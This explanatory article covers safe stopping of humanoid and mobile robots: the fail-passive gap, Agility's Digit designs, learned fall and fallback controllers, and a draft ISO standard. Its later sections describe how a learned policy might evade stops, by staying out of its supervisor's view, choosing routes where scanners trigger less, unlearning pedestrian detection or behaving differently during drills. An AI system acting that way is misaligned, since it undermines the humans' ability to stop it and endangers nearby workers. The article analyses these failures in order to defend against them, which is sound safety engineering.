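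## How can a robot be stopped if it falls when its power is cut?

A robot that needs its motors to stay upright has to get into a pose it can hold without them, such as sitting, before a safety controller cuts their power. Until then, the stop depends on the robot's balance controller. On many humanoids that controller is a learned policy, which engineers wanted to keep out of the emergency stop. The alternatives are to build robots that don't need to balance, or to keep people out of range of a fall.

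### Why a humanoid can't simply lose power

An arm bolted to the floor can't topple, and once it has no torque and its brakes have closed, it stays where it is with no computer running. A standing humanoid balances by constantly adjusting its ankles, knees and hips, so without torque its legs fold and it falls.

Full-scale humanoids weigh 30 to 80 kilograms, according to Meng and colleagues. If one that weighed 60 kilograms and stood 1.7 metres tall tipped over at its feet like a rigid pole, the fall would release about 500 joules, and the head would hit the floor at about 7 metres a second, or 25 kilometres an hour. A real robot folds at the knees and usually lands more slowly, but it can still hit anyone within about its own height.

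A walking humanoid can't freeze in mid-stride either. In a standard simplified model of balance, a robot comes to rest only if its foot covers a point ahead of its centre of mass, called the capture point:

distance to the capture point = v × √(h / g)

Here v is the robot's speed, h is the height of its centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With h at 0.85 metres, the distance is 9 centimetres at 0.3 metres a second, and the front of the foot may be long enough to cover that. At 1 metre a second it is 29 centimetres, so the robot has to take another step before it can stand still. Ding and colleagues point out that braking too hard can therefore cause the fall that the stop was meant to prevent. The time a stop needs also depends on whether the robot has one foot or two on the ground when the command arrives.

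### The fail-passive gap

A balancing robot is safe only while something actively controls it, but machine safety standards assume that a machine without power is safe. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this problem the *fail-passive gap* in their August 2026 paper.

The team built a work cell to find out exactly where the established methods stop working. In a space of 3 by 1.5 metres, a Unitree G1 carries a small cube between two stations on a conveyor. The conveyor closes off most of the cell, and a light curtain guards the open side. The stop has three stages:

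- detection, by the light curtain or an emergency stop button;
- evaluation, by a certified safety controller outside the robot;
- reaction, by the robot, which halts and stays standing.

No relay or contactor cuts the robot's power, so the stop relies on the robot's ordinary computer and the manufacturer's walking controller. After a stop, someone has to clear the cell and acknowledge the stop before work resumes. The robot also has a laser-based obstacle stop, but the team left it out of the safety argument because nobody has established how reliable it is.

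In the Siemens reference circuit, two contactors carry out the reaction stage. On the G1, an uncertified computer and a walking controller do this instead, and their failure rate is unknown. Suppose a humanoid works round the clock, someone stops it once a day, and it falls in one stop out of 1,000. That gives 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ falls an hour, about 7,000 times the combined failure rate of the reference circuit's other two stages, so a better button would make almost no difference.

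The robot was still standing at the end of all 12 of the team's tests with a lost link, but a robot that fell in 22% of its stops would still have a 5% chance of passing all 12. The team also planned 20 to 30 trials each for emergency stops and intrusions while the robot walks, picks up the cube or puts it down. Results on reliability, false alarms and stopping distance are to follow in a later study.

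The paper does give a time for each step of a stop:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| Signal enters the safety controller | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller completes a cycle | 15–40 ms |
| Radio message arrives | Normally 30–39 ms, at most 192 ms |
| Robot's computer handles the message | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 0.3–1.0 s |

Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, which is the total with the normal radio delay. With the full 192 milliseconds that the watchdog allows, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds, as long as the slowest of the 12 tests. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds and 2 metres in 1.3, so the light curtain has to be at least that far from the robot, plus an allowance for a hand reaching through. The cell is only 1.5 metres across in one direction, and the robot may be walking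 towards the curtain, so the team restricts the robot's route and speed.

It is also unclear which category of stop this is. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to category 1, but the motors stay powered to hold the robot upright. That fits category 2 better, and the electrical standard doesn't allow an emergency stop to end with the motors powered.

The paper does not claim that the whole system reaches SIL 3, although the parts outside the robot could. It leaves three things uncertified: the robot's computer, the handover from that computer to the walking controller, and the walking controller's ability to keep the robot upright during and after the stop. Until someone can assess them, the paper recommends reducing how often the robot has to stop, limiting its walking speed to one from which it can recover its balance, and physically protecting people in case it falls.

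### Agility's successive designs

Agility Robotics had the same problem with Digit, its humanoid for warehouses and factories. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes several changes to the stop. By the third generation, the robot's only functional safety feature was a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell if communication with the robot failed. Stopping when a signal disappears is good practice on a wheeled robot, but it made communication faults a new danger on Digit.

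The next version of Digit had an onboard safety controller that could step in if the main control system had a bug or made a bad decision. It also had a category 1 stop, which brought the robot to a controlled halt before cutting the power, including when communication failed. On-site staff got a handheld control pendant. According to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the controller's safety functions meet performance level d. That rating doesn't cover the software that keeps Digit balanced. Agility Robotics judged that these measures still didn't guarantee the safety of people nearby, and put every robot it deployed behind physical barriers.

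Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work without them. It uses AI and new sensors to detect people, and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position", in the company's words, quoted in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). In a promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, said the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that a separate company, FORT Robotics, supplies a safety pendant with which a supervisor can stop the robot, and that Digit 5 should ship in 2027.

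Agility has a commercial reason to remove the barriers. Its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, argues that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass walls, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The same report gives Agility's total operating experience as more than 65,000 hours. Even if no stop had failed dangerously in that time, we could only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the dangerous failure rate is below about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ an hour. That limit is too high to demonstrate SIL 1, and the robots ran those hours behind barriers, before Digit 5 went on sale.

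### Standing, sitting and the unfinished standard

Designers haven't agreed on a safe state for legged robots. Ding and colleagues chose a balanced standstill, while Digit 5 can also sit. The choice affects how long the balance controller has to keep working. If the controller fails at random once in 1,000 hours, the chance that it fails is about 1 in 1.8 million during a two-second sit and 1 in 6,000 during ten minutes of standing. Both figures are optimistic, since whatever made someone press the stop button may also have upset the robot's balance.

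Standing takes less time than sitting down, keeps the robot in place and lets it resume work quickly, which suits a protective stop that may happen many times a day. Sitting down moves a heavy body when people may be close, and could trap a foot or crush a dropped box. But an emergency stop must eventually cut the power, and only a pose like sitting lets the robot lose power without falling. Damage from a fall could also give the robot a reason to avoid the stop.

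A new standard, ISO 25785-1, may settle part of the question. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as needing active control to stay balanced and possibly becoming unstable without power. They may have any number of legs or wheels, so the standard includes two-wheeled balancing robots. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. Among other things, it leaves out household robots, robots that a person steers remotely, exoskeletons, and dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal. A second part will cover installing the robots at a particular site.

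In June 2026, ISO listed the first part as a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning consultation had begun. It still needs a wider vote before publication. A project to adopt it as a European standard began in January 2026, according to DIN. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* describes multi-day working group meetings where manufacturers and safety engineers debate the wording in detail. Novanta, a supplier of robot components, takes part in them. So does Agility, which proposed the standard, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*.

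A humanoid can't rely on keeping its distance from people, which makes the group's task harder. Ordinary mobile robots are safe mainly because they avoid contact and stop when someone comes too close. Melonee Wise, then at Agility, told Tech Briefs that this principle doesn't suit a robot whose main value comes from touching things.

### Fallback controllers and stops that come at a bad moment

Engineers can give the robot a separate fallback controller used only for stopping, rather than rely on the task policy to stop well. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, tested one on a G1 that carries an object from a conveyor cart to another place and puts it down. When someone triggers a stop, the fallback controller takes over and brings the robot to a fixed standing pose.

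To find out which situations this works in, the team defined the *stoppability* of a situation as the probability that the fallback controller reaches its final pose within a time limit, without a fall, a collision or a joint going past its limit. They estimated it by recording situations during the task, starting the fallback controller from each one in simulation, and noting whether the stop succeeded.

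The fallback controller failed to stop the robot safely in about 28% of the moments sampled evenly from the simulated task. These failures clustered around picking up and putting down the object. Typically the robot's legs stayed still while its upper body hit something, because the controller moves the arms to their final position without any information about the surroundings. So a humanoid can keep its balance and still make an emergency worse by moving its arms.

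Sun and colleagues then trained a neural network to recognise these situations as the robot works, so that it could be stopped while this was still safe. On five new runs with the real robot, the network identified 94.1% of the unsafe moments but only 70.0% of the safe ones, so stopping at every warning would interrupt a lot of safe work. The network is also less reliable in conditions unlike those it was trained on. When the team made the simulated floor grippier, the network identified only 74.7% of unsafe moments, down from 88.8%, because the robot began to trip in ways that were missing from the training data.

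At its most cautious setting, the network caught over 99% of unsafe moments in simulation, which does not satisfy SIL 2, although Sun and colleagues argue that it does. SIL 2 allows up to one failure in 100 demands for a function needed less than once a year, but this robot gets into unsafe positions every time it handles an object. If that happened ten times an hour, the network would miss one about every 16 hours. A miss matters only if the robot has to stop at that moment, but the test doesn't show that this is rare enough. Three of the researchers, including Ding, also worked on the August paper, which describes the network's output as a probabilistic confidence and not a certifiable guarantee.

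The fallback controller in this experiment was also a trained policy, so stopping the robot safely still depended on a learned component. A simpler controller would be easier to verify, particularly if it only had to finish one step and sit the robot down from a slow walk. It would still need its own tilt and joint sensors, a safety-rated computer and working leg motors, since no controller can use a failed motor to balance.

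### Whose damage does a learned fall controller count?

When a fall is unavoidable, the robot can at least fall well. The controller that Meng and colleagues trained waits until a small neural network predicts a fall, then takes over from the walking controller. In simulation, the prediction came 0.41 seconds before impact on average. The team compared four responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls:

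| Response to the fall | Average peak contact force | Contact with head or hands |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running the walking controller | 4,036 N | 99% |
| Hold a stiff upright pose | 3,132 N | 82% |
| Let the joints move, but damp the motion | 3,138 N | 56% |
| Use the learned fall controller | 1,279 N | 0.7% |

The advantage looks smaller on the real robot. Using motion capture, Meng and colleagues measured a peak impulse of 367 newton-seconds with damped joints and 286 with the learned controller, a reduction of 22%. They limit their claims to flat or nearly flat ground, which excludes stairs and ledges.

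False alarms are also a risk, because each one would make a stable robot fall. The network misclassified 0.06% of stable states in simulation. At 50 predictions a second, that would mean one false alarm every 33 seconds if the errors were spread evenly. They probably aren't, because the test data came from walks that ended in falls, and the real robot had no false alarms when the team pushed it gently.

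The reward accounts for damage only to the robot, which Meng and colleagues weighted by how fragile and costly each body part is. It has no term for hitting a person, and the controller couldn't avoid one anyway, because its inputs, such as joint angles and tilt, don't show where people are. If the designers had put people in the simulation without changing the reward, the controller might have learned to land on them, since a body is softer than a floor and reduces the force on the robot.

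The controller that Shi and colleagues trained learned some movements that could hurt a bystander. The robot stretches out its arms to brace itself, and sometimes turns its waist by 180 degrees. It also forms a triangle with the upper arm to spread the impact, and spreads its legs to lower its body and reduce sliding. Less sliding may help someone a few metres away, but a leg swinging outward is worse for someone next to the robot.

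A designer could add the positions of nearby people to the controller's inputs and penalise contact with them. But if force on a person had a weight of 1, like force on the robot's shoulders, and force on the head kept its weight of 1,000, the controller would still make the robot fall onto a bystander to protect its cameras. And in the half second before impact, there may be no way to fall that misses everyone.

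A learned fall controller also needs power, because it uses the motors to move the arms into place. A category 0 stop would switch those motors off, and the robot would collapse like any other. For the fall controller to work during an emergency stop, the safety controller would have to leave the power on until the robot landed. Meanwhile, safety would depend on another learned policy.

### Comparing the remedies

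| Remedy | What has to work once the stop begins | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Sit, then cut power | Balance, for a few seconds | Slower, and the body moves near people |
| Passive stability, such as a wide wheeled base | Power cut and brakes | Stairs and narrow spaces become difficult |
| Joint brakes, springs or dampers | The brakes or dampers | The robot can still tip over |
| Simple verified fallback controller | Its sensors, its computer and the leg motors | Hard to verify for every step and surface |
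| Exclusion zone | Power cut and barrier | The robot can't work beside people |

Only a passively stable robot and an exclusion zone keep the stop fully independent of the balance controller. Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable than similar wheeled robots and a bigger risk near people. A wheeled base can also brake hard without tipping. If its front wheels are 35 centimetres ahead of a centre of mass 50 centimetres high, it tips forward only when it decelerates at more than about 6.9 m/s², over three times the braking of the warehouse robot in the earlier examples. A company with flat floors may therefore have little reason to choose a legged robot.

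Brakes keep the knees from folding when power is cut, but a robot with locked joints still topples if its center of mass is not over its feet. The simulated falls give a rough idea of the result. Holding a stiff pose led to nearly the same peak force as damping the joints, and to more blows to the head and hands. Brakes are more useful on a robot that is already stable, such as one standing on four legs. Springs can carry part of the robot's weight and slow a collapse, but they add mass and store energy that someone working on the robot has to release safely.

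If an exclusion zone's barrier is farther away than the robot can fall or slide, the safety controller can cut the power at once without endangering bystanders, and the fall damages only the robot and its load. Agility used this arrangement for its earlier robots. It does not protect a technician who is inside the barrier when the robot falls.

For a legged robot that works near people, a designer can combine several of these remedies by giving the robot a deadline to sit down. When someone presses the button, the safety controller immediately cuts power to the arms and lets brakes hold them, because the arms contribute little to balance and caused many of the failed stops in Sun and colleagues' simulations. It leaves the legs powered and commands the robot to sit, then cuts power to the legs once the controller's own sensors show that the robot is down, or after three seconds at the latest.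 A faulty or uncooperative policy could therefore delay the full stop by up to three seconds but couldn't prevent it. The robot would still fall if it hadn't sat down by then, and a person walking towards it could cover 4.8 metres in three seconds.

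## Can a robot still avoid a stop that it cannot disable?

A robot can avoid a stop that it can't disable if its behaviour makes people less likely to press the button in time. A hardwired circuit controls only what happens after the press, so the robot still affects whether someone notices a danger, decides to act and gets to the button. A habit that hides the robot from its supervisor makes a timely press less likely, whether training rewarded the habit or it arose by accident.

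### The links before the circuit

An emergency stop depends on a chain of events. A person notices the danger, decides to act, reaches the button and presses it. Then the circuit cuts the power and the robot stops. In this diagram, arrows show what affects what, and each x marks a path that a hardwired stop removes:

```
danger → notices → decides → reaches → presses → circuit acts → robot stops
  ↑         ↑         ↑         ↑         ↑           x              x
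  └─────────┴─────────┴─────────┴─────────┴───────────┴──────────────┘
                          the robot's actions
```

Hardwiring removes the two paths on the right, provided the robot can't reach the cables or the reset control. The five paths on the left remain. The first is useful because a careful robot creates fewer dangers. The other four affect how often people stop the robot in time when a danger arises.

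Without touching the button, a robot can still affect how soon someone notices trouble, decides to stop it, reaches a button and presses it. If the robot works where the supervisor has a poor view, the supervisor notices trouble later. If it often drives close to things and swerves at the last moment, people may get used to waiting to see what happens. Clutter on the floor slows down anyone running to a wall button, and a button on the robot itself is hard to press while the robot is moving fast.

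Suppose that in a dangerous event the supervisor notices in time with probability 0.97, then decides to act with probability 0.98, reaches the button in time with probability 0.96 and presses it properly with probability 0.99:

0.97 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.99 ≈ 0.90

People therefore press in time in about 90 of 100 dangerous events. Now a retrained policy spends more of the shift far from the supervisor, which lowers the first number to 0.92 and the third to 0.90:

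0.92 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 0.80

Missed stops double from 10 to 20 in 100, although the circuit is unchanged. Neither link gets worse by more than six percentage points, a change too small for anyone to notice from day to day.

The circuit's reliability hardly matters here. In the earlier example with a yearly test, the stop had a 1 in 6,500 chance of being broken at a random moment, which adds about 0.015 missed stops per 100 events. Moving the supervisor's desk could improve safety more than installing a perfect relay.

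The number of dangerous events also matters. If the new policy halved them, from 100 a year to 50, people would still miss only 10 a year and the warehouse would be no less safe than before. An engineer who knows only one of the two numbers can't tell whether the update was an improvement.

A policy that keeps learning under human supervision is more likely to learn such habits specifically because they prevent stops than one trained only in the simulations described earlier, which had no people whose behaviour the robot could influence. The tailgating car that El Mhamdi and colleagues describe has such a habit. The off-switch game treats the person's error rate as fixed, but here the robot can change it.

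### Protective stops and the choice of route

A protective stop needs no human decision, but the robot's behaviour still affects how often it is near people and how well its sensors can detect them.

As before, each two-minute protective stop costs the warehouse robot 3 points, including 1 for the downtime penalty. Suppose it can choose between three routes, and ignore discounting:

| Route | Close passes per shift | Boxes lost to the detour | Protective stops | Points lost |
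|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy aisle | 6 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| Empty aisle | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Aisle where the sensors trigger less | 6 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

If only the first two routes exist, the downtime penalty works as the designer hoped, and training favours the empty aisle. Without the penalty, each stop would take off 2 points, the busy aisle would lose only 12, and training would favour driving past people. But the third route scores higher than both, because the robot passes people as often as in the busy aisle and stops for only one of them.

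The reward counts stops, but the designer cares about how close the robot comes to people. This is easy to fix in simulation, because the training software has the position of every simulated person, including those the simulated scanner misses. Subtracting 3 points for each close pass, whether or not it triggers a stop, changes the losses to 36, 15 and 23 points and makes the empty aisle the best choice. On a real robot, someone has to measure closeness with other sensors, such as fixed cameras. The safety controller can also enforce a low speed wherever coverage is poor, which works whatever the policy has learned.

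A policy that changes how often the scanner triggers is at usage level C in the ISO/IEC scheme. The problem is worse when the policy can also alter the detection. Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *The “big red button” is too late*, imagine a self-driving car that keeps learning on the road and "unlearns" how to recognise pedestrians waiting at junctions, because recognising them made it slow down. As a result, it arrives sooner on average. A separate scanner with fixed settings prevents that failure, but the policy can still choose a route where the scanner detects little.

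### Does the button come too late?

The car is part of a wider argument against relying on a "big red button". Arnold and Scheutz accept, for the sake of argument, that the button works and that designers can keep a system from resisting it. Someone still has to recognise that the system is doing something wrong. If they recognise it only once the harm has begun, pressing the button is too late to prevent all of it. To press it earlier, they would need to know what the system was about to do, and the button doesn't provide that information. Pressing the button also doesn't correct the fault, so the system may do the same thing after a restart.

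A real-world example is Volkswagen, whose engineers made cars that recognised an emissions test and polluted less during it. Finding and correcting the flaw mattered more in this case than switching anything off.

Arnold and Scheutz propose an "ethical core", a layer of software underneath the one that runs the AI. From time to time, it copies the AI and connects the copy to a simulation that starts out matching the robot's real surroundings, while the original keeps working. The copy then gets a task in which one response is clearly right. If the copy passes, the core deletes it. If it fails, a minimal shutdown program takes over the physical robot and brings it to a state where it can safely lose power, and the core freezes the AI.

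One example is a rescue robot that gets credit for each wounded person it reports, and learns that wounding healthy people is a quick way to find more. The core should catch this in simulation before anyone is hurt. The design also matters for whether the robot learns to avoid stops, because only a simulated copy took the offending action, so the real robot has no action of its own to connect with the shutdown.

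Someone who defends the emergency stop button can accept much of this. Arnold and Scheutz want to keep the button as one form of backup, which is close to ISO's view of the emergency stop as a complementary measure. Some dangers also don't start with a bad decision by the robot. A stack of boxes can tip over or a wheel can come off. No test of the policy would have predicted these events, but a person standing nearby can see them happen.

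The core needs a simulation that the AI can't tell from reality and enough scenarios to cover whatever might go wrong. Its designers accept that passing its tests doesn't guarantee the AI is safe. The core also runs on the same computer as the AI it is testing. If it misses a fault, someone will still need the emergency stop button.

The objection is strongest when things happen fast. If a supervisor takes two seconds to notice a problem and press the button, a robot moving at 2 metres a second travels four metres and then needs another metre to brake. Anyone who steps out three metres ahead of it depends on the scanner and the speed limit. If the robot is slowly pushing a rack out of line, a two-second delay makes little difference. The objection therefore supports testing policies earlier and more often, but gives little reason to leave out the button.

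### People who avoid stops

People who work with the robot face a downtime penalty too. If an emergency stop takes ten minutes to clear, the warehouse handles ten fewer boxes, and whoever pressed the button may have to explain a missed target. If the robot is a humanoid that falls when it loses power, they may also have to explain the repair bill. This gives people a reason to hesitate before pressing the button and to disable safeguards that keep interrupting their work.

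For DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, Germany's statutory accident insurers surveyed 839 people between 2020 and 2022, mostly workplace safety professionals. On average, respondents estimated that staff defeat safeguards on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. The occasion they named most often was finding and clearing faults (63.3%). Just over half knew of a case where a superior had been aware that a safeguard was defeated, and 21.3% had seen a manufacturer's own employees defeat one.

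These are estimates by people who answered a questionnaire circulated at trade fairs and on social media, so those with a strong interest in the subject may be over-represented. The survey asked about guards and protective devices and had no category for emergency stops. While 45.4% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, only 14.9% said so of devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less. That is mildly encouraging for robots that rely on scanners.

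It isn't clear that the problem is shrinking, although most respondents thought it was. A study the insurers published in 2006 put the share of affected machines at 37% or more, according to DGUV. The newer report says that study covered metalworking machines, and gives a figure of 39.6% for wood and metal companies.

Management seems to matter a good deal. Where superiors tolerated bypassing, respondents estimated that safeguards were bypassed on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and accidents from bypassed safeguards were about twice as common. Some of that gap may arise because people who know about the bypassing in their company also know about the accidents it causes.

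Hardwiring prevents the robot from changing the safety circuit directly, but its behaviour can still lead a person to change it. If the robot's driving sets off the scanner thirty times a shift, a frustrated worker may bypass the scanner. A policy that keeps the robot well clear of people gives workers less reason to do this, so a low number of protective stops can be good for the safeguard as well as for output.

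### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Commercial pressure can also affect the people who design the stop. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in a California federal court on 21 November 2025. He says the company dismissed several of his proposals in its hurry to reach the market and fired him days after he raised safety concerns (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025).

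Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) lists allegations that Figure removed or downgraded safety features, including an emergency stop certification, and that employees stood close to robots without reliable emergency stop controls. *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a summary by the law firm DDG, adds that Gruendel had recommended in writing that the company keep a certified emergency stop. His most detailed warnings came a few days before his dismissal and covered the end of work on safety certification.

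Figure denies the allegations. *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and that the claims are "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". As of early December 2026, no trial had tested the claims, according to *Leader spotlight* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026).

An uncertified emergency stop may work as well as a certified one, but staff and customers have to take the manufacturer's word for it. If these allegations are true, people weakened the assurance behind the two links that hardwiring is supposed to secure, and they did it for ordinary business reasons. None of the allegations involves a robot influencing its own stop.

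### Hold-to-run controls and extra buttons

With a *hold-to-run* control, the robot moves only while a person holds the control, and stops when they let go. An *enabling device* is similar, except that a separate control starts the motion. Many enabling devices have three positions and also stop the machine when someone squeezes hard, since a frightened person may clench a hand instead of opening it.

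The person holding the control stops the robot by letting go, instead of reaching for a stop and pressing it. If those two steps can no longer fail, the chance of a stop in time in the worse of the two earlier cases rises from 0.80 to 0.92 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90, which makes up for the drop caused by the robot's new habits. The robot also stops if the person faints or drops the control. But the person still has to notice the danger, and the robot can still affect whether they do.

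Enabling and hold-to-run devices need a person at each robot, so a fleet of twenty would need twenty people holding controls, which defeats the purpose of making it autonomous. The devices make more sense for setting up a robot, clearing a jam or trying out a new policy. These are also among the jobs for which people most often defeat safeguards, and *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* suggests the devices as alternatives that give people less reason to do so. If training counts the time after a release as downtime, however, it rewards the robot for whatever behaviour keeps the person holding on.

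Extra buttons shorten the distance a person has to walk to stop the robot. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second takes five seconds to reach a button eight metres away, and the warehouse robot can travel ten metres in that time. Reaching a button two metres away takes 1.25 seconds. Pallets are also less likely to block several buttons at once, but a robot working in a far corner may be a long way from all of them. A safety controller that keeps the robot out of a marked area around each button would prevent it from blocking the buttons with pallets, but wouldn't bring a button any closer to the far corner.

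Remote buttons let someone outside the aisle stop the robot, if they pick up the right transmitter and can see what is happening. A remote supervisor who relies on the robot's own cameras sees only what the robot is facing, so fixed cameras are better.

### Stops in the reward and in the choice of version

Logging stops as truncation removes the reward for preventing them, but it doesn't prevent habits that reduce stops by accident. The incentive can also return when engineers choose which version of a policy to release.

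Suppose two versions of a robot's policy both move one box a minute while running. People stop the first for 20 minutes in an eight-hour shift and the second for only 5, because they notice its mistakes less often. The first moves 460 boxes and the second 475. An engineer who compares boxes per shift will pick the second, and after many rounds of this the fleet will run policies that people rarely stop, even though no reward was based on stopping. Comparing boxes per minute of running time removes the advantage, because both versions then score one box a minute.

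### Auditing the demand rate

The remaining safeguard is to check after each update whether the demand rate, or how often a stop is called for, has changed. The audit needs an independent count of these demands as well as the number of stops. For example, fixed cameras might record 200 close approaches a week under the old policy, while the robots make 180 protective stops. If there are 100 approaches and 90 stops under the new policy, the robots are keeping away from people. If there are 200 approaches and 160 stops, the robots are stopping in a smaller share of close approaches than before.

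Emergency stops are rare. If people need the button once every ten years per robot, a fleet of 1,000 produces about two presses a week, or about 20 in ten weeks. The team would see 12 or fewer presses in that time about 4% of the time if the rate had not changed, and about 79% of the time if it had halved, so detecting a halving takes roughly ten weeks. A team that retrains every week would never run any one version for that long.

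Drills are a quicker test, in which someone stages a harmless mock emergency and the team records whether the supervisor presses the button in time. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in timely presses from 90% to 80%, the team needs about 200 drills with each version, which is a lot of work but possible for major updates. The drills should come without warning, because people who expect one will be more alert than usual. The policy shouldn't be able to recognise them either, since it could behave differently during drills, as Volkswagen's cars did during emissions tests. The team should also decide in advance how large a fall would make it withdraw the new version, because the warehouse may already be relying on the extra boxes by the time the results arrive.
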